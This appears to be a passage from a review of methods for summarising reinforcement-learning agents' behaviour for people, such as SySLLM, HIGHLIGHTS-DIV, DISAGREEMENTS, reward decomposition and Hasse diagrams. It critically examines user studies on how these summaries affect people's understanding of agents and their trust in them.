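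In one study, 192 people recruited online watched a two-minute video of an agent and then rated a SySLLM text summary and a HIGHLIGHTS-DIV video summary of the same agent. They rated the text higher on all eight scales, including clarity, completeness and accuracy, and 75.5 per cent preferred it overall. They then saw either text or video summaries of the three door-unlocking agents and matched each summary to one of three short clips. Both groups did better than guessing, and their accuracy did not differ significantly for any agent, though people with text were significantly more confident about the short-sighted agent.

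One participant had noticed the agent turning at odd moments and praised the text because "The summary explains why." But the language model was given only the agent's observations, actions and rewards. Any reason in the summary was therefore an inference from the outside, much like a viewer's, though it read as an explanation.

### When a description fits for the wrong reason

A summary can be true of everything the agent did without identifying what the agent responds to. On the coloured grid, "when blue is beside it, it steps on to blue" and "when the centre is beside it, it steps to the centre" predict the same moves. The agent has no feature for position, so only the description by colour identifies what it responds to.

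None of the checks so far would reveal the error. McCalmone and colleagues measure *fidelity*, the share of the agent's actions that match the graph, over about 2,000 steps in the same environment. CAPS forms its groups before it labels them, so a poor choice of predicates cannot lower the graph's fidelity, which the researchers count as an advantage. For the same reason, a high fidelity score is not evidence that the labels are right. Someone could replace the labels in the three-group graph with "in a corner", "in the middle of a side" and "in the centre", and the score would stay the same.

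SySLLM can describe a policy only in terms that its captioner records. If the captions give positions and omit colours, the language model can describe the policy only by position. If they give both, the records support both descriptions equally, and the model may use whichever sounds more natural. Experts who watched the same board could easily make the same choice, and the summary would score well for agreeing with them. Admoni and colleagues suggest showing clips of the agent beside each claim. This would help viewers catch claims that the records contradict, but every clip from this board would fit both descriptions.

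Even a summary in the agent's own features can have this problem. Of the three tiles from which the agent steps left, only the red one has blue on its left. "Standing on red" and "blue on the left" therefore have the same effect on the value, so Topin and Veloso's algorithm has no basis for choosing between them when it splits the group.

We can tell the two descriptions apart by finding a state in which they predict different actions. Suppose we move the blue tile to the top left corner, make the centre white, and start the agent on the middle tile of the left-hand column. The description by position predicts a step right, into the centre, while the description by colour predicts a step up, on to the blue tile. The agent now has white under it, blue above it and white on the other three sides, the same as on the bottom middle tile of the original board. It will therefore step up, which the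 description by position fails to predict.

The starting tile matters. If the agent started on the top middle tile instead, it would be on white with blue on its left. This never happens on the original board, where the tile to the right of blue is red. An agent trained only on that board might do anything in this state, so a step in the wrong direction would not show which feature it normally uses. A good test breaks the coincidence but keeps each part of the state familiar to the agent.

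More testing of the usual kind is no substitute. If blue is in the centre on 95 boards out of 100, a summary that describes behaviour by position will be right on at least 95 per cent of randomly chosen boards, and its few errors may be mistaken for noise. For example, it took a deliberate mismatch between instruction and camera viewpoint to show that Xing and colleagues' robot policy was following the viewpoint.

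Such a test requires someone to suspect the cue, and few people would think to include the camera's viewpoint in a list of predicates. Failed predictions can point to a missing predicate. If two states fit the same description and the agent acts differently in them, its policy must depend on something the description leaves out, unless it chose at random. Researchers can then compare the agent's inputs in the two states and change the differences one at a time to see which one changes the action. This is easier than finding out what a human teacher noticed, because all of a program's inputs are available and researchers can test it on as many altered states as they like. However, some alterations will produce states that could never occur, and the agent's response to those may reveal little about its normal behaviour.

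## How much do summaries improve people's judgement of agents?

Whether a summary helps depends on the viewer's task, and a method that helps with one task may do little for another. Someone buying a self-driving car has to choose between models, while someone riding in one has to know when to take the wheel. Amir and Amir's Pac-Man experiments tested only how well people chose between agents. Later studies have tested several other kinds of judgement.

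### Describing an agent's strategy

In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) asked 133 people online to analyse three Pac-Man players. One had learned from the normal game score. Another had earned rewards only for power pills, the large pills that let Pac-Man eat ghosts. The third had received an extra penalty of 100 whenever a ghost caught it. Participants named up to three objects they thought mattered most to each player and described its strategy in their own words.

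Four groups of 33 or 34 people took part. Two groups watched clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and two watched random clips. One group of each kind also saw a *saliency map*, a green overlay marking the parts of the image that most influenced the player's choice. Participants gained points for naming the right objects and lost points for naming wrong ones. They also chose the better player from each pair, where guessing would be right half the time.

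| Clips | Saliency map | Score for naming objects | Right choices between players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 1.5 | 54% |
| Random | Yes | 0.73 | 65% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | No | 2.5 | 70% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | Yes | 2.55 | 71% |

The choice of clips clearly affected how well people named the objects, with or without the maps. Adding the maps did not significantly improve performance, and among people shown random clips, those who also saw the maps did worse. Huber and colleagues tested only for an improvement and report a p-value of 0.965 for this comparison. That implies a p-value of about 0.035 for a test in the other direction, so the maps may have hurt performance here.

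The maps looked more useful when judged by people's written descriptions. Among people who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, descriptions scored an average of 2.13 with maps and 1.50 without, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.088). People with maps more often noticed that the players responded mainly to the area around Pac-Man.

Many participants seem to have ignored the overlays, since fewer than a third of participants' explanations mentioned them. Some people found the overlays hard to follow in a moving video, and others misread them. In pilot tests, some people admired an agent that had not yet learned what was important, because its attention was spread over the whole maze and they thought it was taking more into account.

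The scores for objects depend on the researchers' own view of each player's strategy. The researchers based the correct answers largely on the rewards, but they acknowledge that a player rewarded for power pills may not look at the pills as a person would. A viewer who correctly identified some other cue could have lost points.

Huber and colleagues also had to change HIGHLIGHTS-DIV's importance score to use it with this version of the game. The game has nine actions, several of which do the same thing, and an agent may never learn accurate Q-values for those it ignores. They therefore subtracted the second-highest Q-value, instead of the lowest, from the highest. This makes the score less sensitive to badly estimated Q-values, but also to real danger. On the grid of coloured tiles, a corner beside red now scores 1, the same as a white tile beside blue, because the agent has a harmless second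 choice in both.

### Choosing between two agents

Choosing the better player was easier with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips than with random ones when neither group saw saliency maps. With maps, the difference was small and not significant.

*I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) points out that summarizing two competent agents separately can make them hard to compare. Two good drivers will probably both treat a child in the road as an important moment, and both will brake. If their summaries consist of such moments, the drivers look alike even if one of them merges dangerously. If the summaries show different situations, the viewer cannot see how each driver would have handled the other's situations.

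Their algorithm, DISAGREEMENTS, produces a joint summary of two agents:

1. Run one agent, the leader, in a simulator, and check at every state what the other agent would do there.
2. If the other agent would act differently, let it act from that state for a few steps, record the result, and return to the state where they parted.
3. Continue with the leader until the next disagreement.
4. Repeat the whole process with the roles reversed, because the leader determines which situations come up.
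5. Score the disagreements and show the highest-scoring ones, leaving out clips that overlap too much or end in the same state.

Agents may disagree constantly over trivial matters, so the score compares where each disagreement leads:

importance = | V(s₁) − V(s₂) |,

where s₁ and s₂ are the states that the two agents reach after the same number of steps. V(s) is the sum of both agents' estimates of how good state s is. To make the estimates comparable, the algorithm first rescales each agent's Q-values so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.

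Suppose two cars come up behind a lorry. The table shows how each might rate the outcomes of three different disagreements:

| Disagreement | Value of car A's outcome, to A and B | Value of car B's outcome, to A and B | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| They pass on different sides and end up in the same position | 0.8 + 0.8 | 0.8 + 0.8 | 0 |
| A gets past and B is stuck behind the lorry | 0.9 + 0.8 | 0.3 + 0.4 | 1.0 |
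| A drives fast with a small gap, B slowly with a large one | 0.9 + 0.3 | 0.3 + 0.9 | 0 |

The algorithm rightly leaves out the first disagreement and selects the second. But it also leaves out the third, in which each car rates its own outcome higher, even though a buyer choosing between speed and caution would want to see that disagreement.

Amitai and Amir tested the summaries on 74 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, using three players of the game Frogger. The best player scored 110,000 points on average, and the other two scored 55,000 and 50,000. One group saw a separate HIGHLIGHTS summary of each player, and the other saw joint summaries with both players on the screen at once. People with joint summaries chose the better player significantly more often for all three pairs.

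People with separate summaries did poorly even when one player scored twice as much as the other. Several thought the best player was indecisive, probably because one clip showed its frog hopping back and forth between logs. They could not see whether the other player would have done better in the same place. The experiment does not show how much of the benefit came from the choice of disagreements, since seeing two players side by side may also help.

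### Identifying an agent's priorities

Sometimes neither agent is better, and the viewer needs to know what each one is trying to achieve. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, replaced saliency maps with a breakdown of the expected reward. The agent learns a separate Q-value for each source of reward and acts on their sum:

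Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a), with one term for each source c.

On the grid of coloured tiles, the Q-values in the top right corner would break down like this:

| Action | From blue | From red | From white | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step left | 10 | 0 | −1 | 9 |
| Step down | 10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |

The totals show that stepping left is better, and the breakdown shows that red is the reason.

The researchers trained four agents to drive on a simulated motorway and three to play Pac-Man, each with different priorities. For each pair of goals, such as driving fast and staying in the right-hand lane, participants said which one the agent prioritised or that it favoured neither. After screening, 127 participants remained in the motorway study and 159 in the Pac-Man study. Some watched videos, while others saw still images of the same moments with bar charts of the reward. The researchers selected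 the moments either with HIGHLIGHTS or at random.

The charts significantly improved people's answers in both environments, whichever way the moments were chosen. HIGHLIGHTS clips without charts were better than random clips only for Pac-Man. With charts, the choice of moments made no significant difference overall, though it may have mattered for agents whose priorities were close together. The table gives the share of right answers for two such cases:

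| Which matters more? | Random videos | HIGHLIGHTS videos | Random images with charts | HIGHLIGHTS images with charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed or changing lanes (right answer: speed) | 18% | 26% | 44% | 55% |
| Blue ghosts or normal pills (right answer: blue ghosts) | 12% | 30% | 20% | 31% |

These figures are less impressive than they look. Guessing among the three possible answers would be right 33 per cent of the time, and nobody did better than that on the question about ghosts. The researchers also chose these cases after seeing the results.

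Septon and colleagues suggest that the charts may have suited the task too well. Participants had to rank the sources of reward, and the charts displayed the value of each one. In Pac-Man, the researchers determined the correct rankings partly from the agents' Q-values, which are the numbers in the charts. The results are strong evidence that people can read such charts, but weaker evidence that the charts would help them with other tasks, such as predicting a crash. The method also requires an agent trained with separate rewards, and goals that mean something to the viewer.

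Joint summaries helped people less in comparing drivers' traits than in choosing the better player. Amitai and Amir showed 45 people two pairs of drivers with different aims and asked which driver in each pair had more of a certain trait, such as keeping its distance. Everyone saw both joint and separate summaries. The joint ones led to significantly better answers for one pair, mostly because the separate summary of one driver happened to show it only in the right-hand lane. The other pair showed no significant difference. One joint summary showed a driver in an empty lane, where it could go fast, which made it look less concerned about distance than it was.

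### Judging whether feedback helped

A person who corrects an agent may later have to decide whether the correction made it better. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, studied this with 280 people and an agent that collects coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent and marked the moves they would have made differently. A program then looked among a small set of ready-trained policies for the one that agreed best with the corrections so far. Participants knew that this update could make the agent worse. They learned about it in one of four ways:

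- *Notice only* (69 people): a message said that the agent had changed, and the program adopted the update automatically.
- *Same board* (62 people): the old and new policies played side by side on the board where the person had given feedback.
- *Random board* (76 people): the two policies played on a board drawn at random from a set of 18.
- *Salient contrast* (73 people): they played on a board where their scores differed most.

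Participants in every group except the first then chose which policy to keep. A choice counted as correct if the chosen policy had the higher average score over all 18 boards.

People who saw the salient contrast were right significantly more often than the others. The difference was greatest when the update was harmful. They rejected 72.7 per cent of harmful updates, while people who saw the same board rejected only 42.0 per cent. The same board was better for judging whether the agent had improved on that particular board. (The tests appear to treat each person's judgements as independent of one another, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.)

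Solomon and colleagues see the low rejection rate as a sign that people assume feedback helps. This fits earlier research on *automation bias*, the tendency to accept what an automated system does even when it is wrong. But people may also have accepted some unhelpful updates because the evidence they saw was misleading. In the group that received only a notice, 74 per cent of updates improved the agent on the feedback board, but only 65 per cent improved it overall. So at least 9 per cent of updates, about a quarter of those that did not help overall, improved the agent on that board but not overall. Someone who judged the same-board demonstration perfectly would still have accepted these. The study also cannot show what people assume without a demonstration, because the group that saw none had no choice to make.

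The salient contrast can also mislead. If an update gains one point on each of 17 boards and loses five points on another, it is better overall, but the board with the largest difference shows only the loss. Finding that board also requires a known reward, which a program could use to report directly which policy scores higher. Solomon and colleagues acknowledge that their way of choosing boards may not work elsewhere.

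After the last round, participants chose whether they or the agent should play for a bonus. People who had seen the salient contrast chose the agent most often, though the difference was clearly significant only against the random-board group. The salient-contrast group was also the only one in which people who relied on their agent had better agents than people who did not.

### Deciding when to take over

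A supervisor has to recognise situations where an agent will fail. In *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025) built a driving agent with a deliberate flaw. It drove well in three of the four lanes, but in the leftmost it only accelerated or only braked. A good summary should prepare a viewer to take over in that lane.

To score a possible summary, the researchers trained a program to imitate the agent from the summary alone and measured how well it predicted the agent's actions in other recordings. An algorithm searched for high-scoring five-episode summaries by repeatedly combining parts of the best ones found so far. The researchers then showed 160 people a summary with either a high or a low score. Participants then saw pairs of scenes and chose the scene in each pair in which they would take control. In each of the five pairs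 that counted, the agent was about to make a mistake in one of the scenes.

People who had seen a high-scoring summary chose correctly more often than those who had seen a low-scoring one (p = 0.02). This does not show whether the method is better than random clips or no summary. An earlier pilot test also revealed a problem with the score. When a summary contained a crash, people tended to match it with other crash scenes, whatever the agent's speed or lane changes. The imitating program does not give dramatic events extra weight in this way, so Menkes and colleagues suggest adding further rules to account for it.

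### Understanding a team of agents

Several agents are harder to follow than one, especially if each has its own policy and sees only its immediate surroundings. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) summarises what such a team does in a *Hasse diagram*, which shows only the order in which tasks must happen. Suppose robot 1 fetches a ladder, robot 2 clears rubble, and the two then rescue someone together. The diagram has one arrow from the ladder to the rescue and another from the rubble to the rescue, but none between the ladder and the rubble, because neither robot's record shows which came first.

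The method takes each robot's list of completed tasks, draws an arrow from each task to the next, merges tasks that robots did together, and removes arrows implied by others. For one run with nine robots and seven tasks, the resulting Hasse diagram has only eight points. The study compared these diagrams with separate graphs for each robot, similar to those of CAPS. For the same team, the separate graphs had 534 points in total, but they covered 100 runs rather than one. All 100 runs produced different Hasse diagrams, so a viewer who sees only a few may miss much of what the team could do.

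Twenty people, recruited through university mailing lists, used both kinds of summary. They answered questions about which robots could do a task, which were most likely to do it, and whether one task always had to come before another. On average, they got 4.25 out of 6 questions right with the new summaries and 3.1 with the separate graphs, a significant difference. The new summaries also included a table of who did what and a list of rules about the order of tasks. Both are directly relevant to the questions, so the diagram may not be the only reason people scored higher.

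In a second study, 21 people received written answers to questions such as "When do these robots do this task?" The new method distinguished conditions that must hold from those that may matter, while the comparison method gave only definite conditions. People made significantly more correct predictions with the new answers for all three types of question.

### Letting people ask for demonstrations

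Qian and Unhelkar (2022), in *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents*, let viewers choose some of the examples. Their system, AI Teacher, selects short sequences of an agent's behaviour using a model of what the viewer believes. Viewers can also set up a situation, for instance by moving a robot or removing a fire, and see what the robot would do.

In the experiment, 24 people at Rice University learned about three simulated robots, with 25 examples per robot. A program chose the examples for one robot, the person requested those for another, and the third robot's examples were a mixture of the two. For each robot, people then predicted its action in 20 situations and ranked its objectives.

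On average, people predicted 75 per cent of the actions correctly. How they had learned did not significantly affect their predictions (p = 0.17) or their understanding of the robot's objectives (p = 0.22). Even so, the paper concludes that interactivity improves understanding. In its most striking result, people scored 90 per cent on a recycling robot after a mixture of examples and 68 per cent after examples chosen by a program. But only eight people learned about that robot in each way. The program also chose its examples with an earlier method by Huang and colleagues, while the mixture used AI Teacher's own method, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of asking.

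People who requested every example themselves did about as well as those who saw a mixture of requested examples and ones the program chose. Qian and Unhelkar suggest that viewers may know better than a program what they have not yet understood. Letting viewers request examples could therefore help with the mismatch between representations, but only for features they think of. A viewer who suspects that a feature matters can test it directly, even if the program's model of the viewer does not include it.

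How hard a robot was to understand did not depend on how many states it had. Many participants quickly understood the recycling robot, which has about 80,000 states. Several found a navigation robot with only 400 states the hardest, perhaps because it sometimes drove backwards, which they did not expect.

### Measured and felt understanding

Researchers can measure understanding by how well people predict or choose, or they can ask people how confident or satisfied they are. The results often differ:

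| Study | Measured performance | How people felt |
|---|---|---|
| Huber and colleagues | Selected clips helped people describe players and, without maps, choose between them | More satisfied with selected clips when describing players; no significant difference when choosing |
| Amitai and Amir | Joint summaries led to better choices between Frogger players | No significant difference in confidence or satisfaction |
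| Septon and colleagues | Reward charts helped people identify priorities | Little difference between charts and selected clips |
| Solomon and colleagues | Salient contrasts helped people reject harmful updates | No significant difference in overall satisfaction |
| Boggess and colleagues, summaries | More right answers about the team | Higher rating for completeness, but not on six other scales |
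| Qian and Unhelkar | No significant difference | Better learning experience when people could ask for examples |

In most of these studies, people performed better but didn't feel that they understood more. AI Teacher made people feel that they understood more, but didn't significantly improve their performance. Similarly, people preferred SySLLM's written summaries to videos, but matched summaries to agents about equally well with both.

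One reason may be that people rarely find out whether their answers are right and often see only one kind of summary, so they judge it by how clear it seems. Participants in the *Assessing Policy Updates* study, for example, gave the same-board demonstration the highest rating for showing how their feedback had changed the agent. It did show that, but it was a poor guide to whether the agent had improved elsewhere.

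Performance and satisfaction sometimes improve together. In the study of written answers about robot teams, people performed better and gave higher ratings on all seven scales. Where small groups showed no significant difference in satisfaction, people may still have felt differently. Still, a designer who relied on satisfaction alone would have missed most of the improvements in the table.

### Small samples, simple tasks and stand-in users

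Three of the studies above had fewer than 50 participants in at least one experiment, and larger studies often split people into groups of 30 to 40. Groups this small can reveal large effects but often miss moderate ones. Researchers also compared many pairs of agents and groups, and often tested only for a difference in the direction they expected, which makes it easier to get a significant result. Results close to the usual significance threshold of 0.05 are therefore tentative.

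All the agents acted in games or simple simulators. Huber and colleagues chose Pac-Man because anybody can learn the rules quickly and the score is an objective measure of which player is better. On a real road, passengers may disagree about whether a faster car is better than a safer one. But simple games also limit what an agent can do. Septon and colleagues suspect that HIGHLIGHTS did not help on their simulated motorway because the driving agents had too few ways to behave differently.

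Most participants were online workers or people at universities, whereas the intended users include clinicians and rescue workers. Expertise may change which explanations help. In the saliency-map study, 19 participants had taken a course in AI or done research on it. Among them, those who saw saliency maps chose better between players than those who didn't, but this is weak evidence because each group had only four or five such people. Huber and colleagues suggest that the maps may suit developers who are looking for faults. They plan to test summaries in healthcare, where medical experts may know little about AI.

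### Can a summary create unwarranted trust?

Trust in an agent is unwarranted when someone relies on it more than its abilities justify. Clips can encourage such trust just by leaving out the agent's failures, as random clips did in Frost and colleagues' four-room maze.

Viewers also add their own interpretations. Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Can you see how I learn?*, showed 43 people videos of two agents at the beginning, middle and end of their training. In 832 statements, participants credited the agents with goals, knowledge and ways of making decisions. Some inferred that the agents learned by reasoning, although both learned by trial and error. The study did not measure trust, but it suggests that viewers might easily expect an agent to cope with a new situation by reasoning.

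A summary can also make people trust an agent too little. For example, one awkward clip made the best Frogger agent look indecisive. Adding more failures to every summary would therefore not solve the problem.

Many of the experiments cannot detect unwarranted trust. Huber and colleagues measure appropriate trust by asking people to choose between two agents, but someone can correctly pick the safer of two dangerous cars and still rely on it too much. Asking people when they would take over from the agent is a better test, because an agent may deserve trust in one lane and not in another. Menkes and colleagues asked this, but they compared one summary with another. To test whether summaries themselves create unwarranted trust, researchers would also need a group that sees no summary, and would have to compare how often each group leaves the agent in control when it is about to fail.
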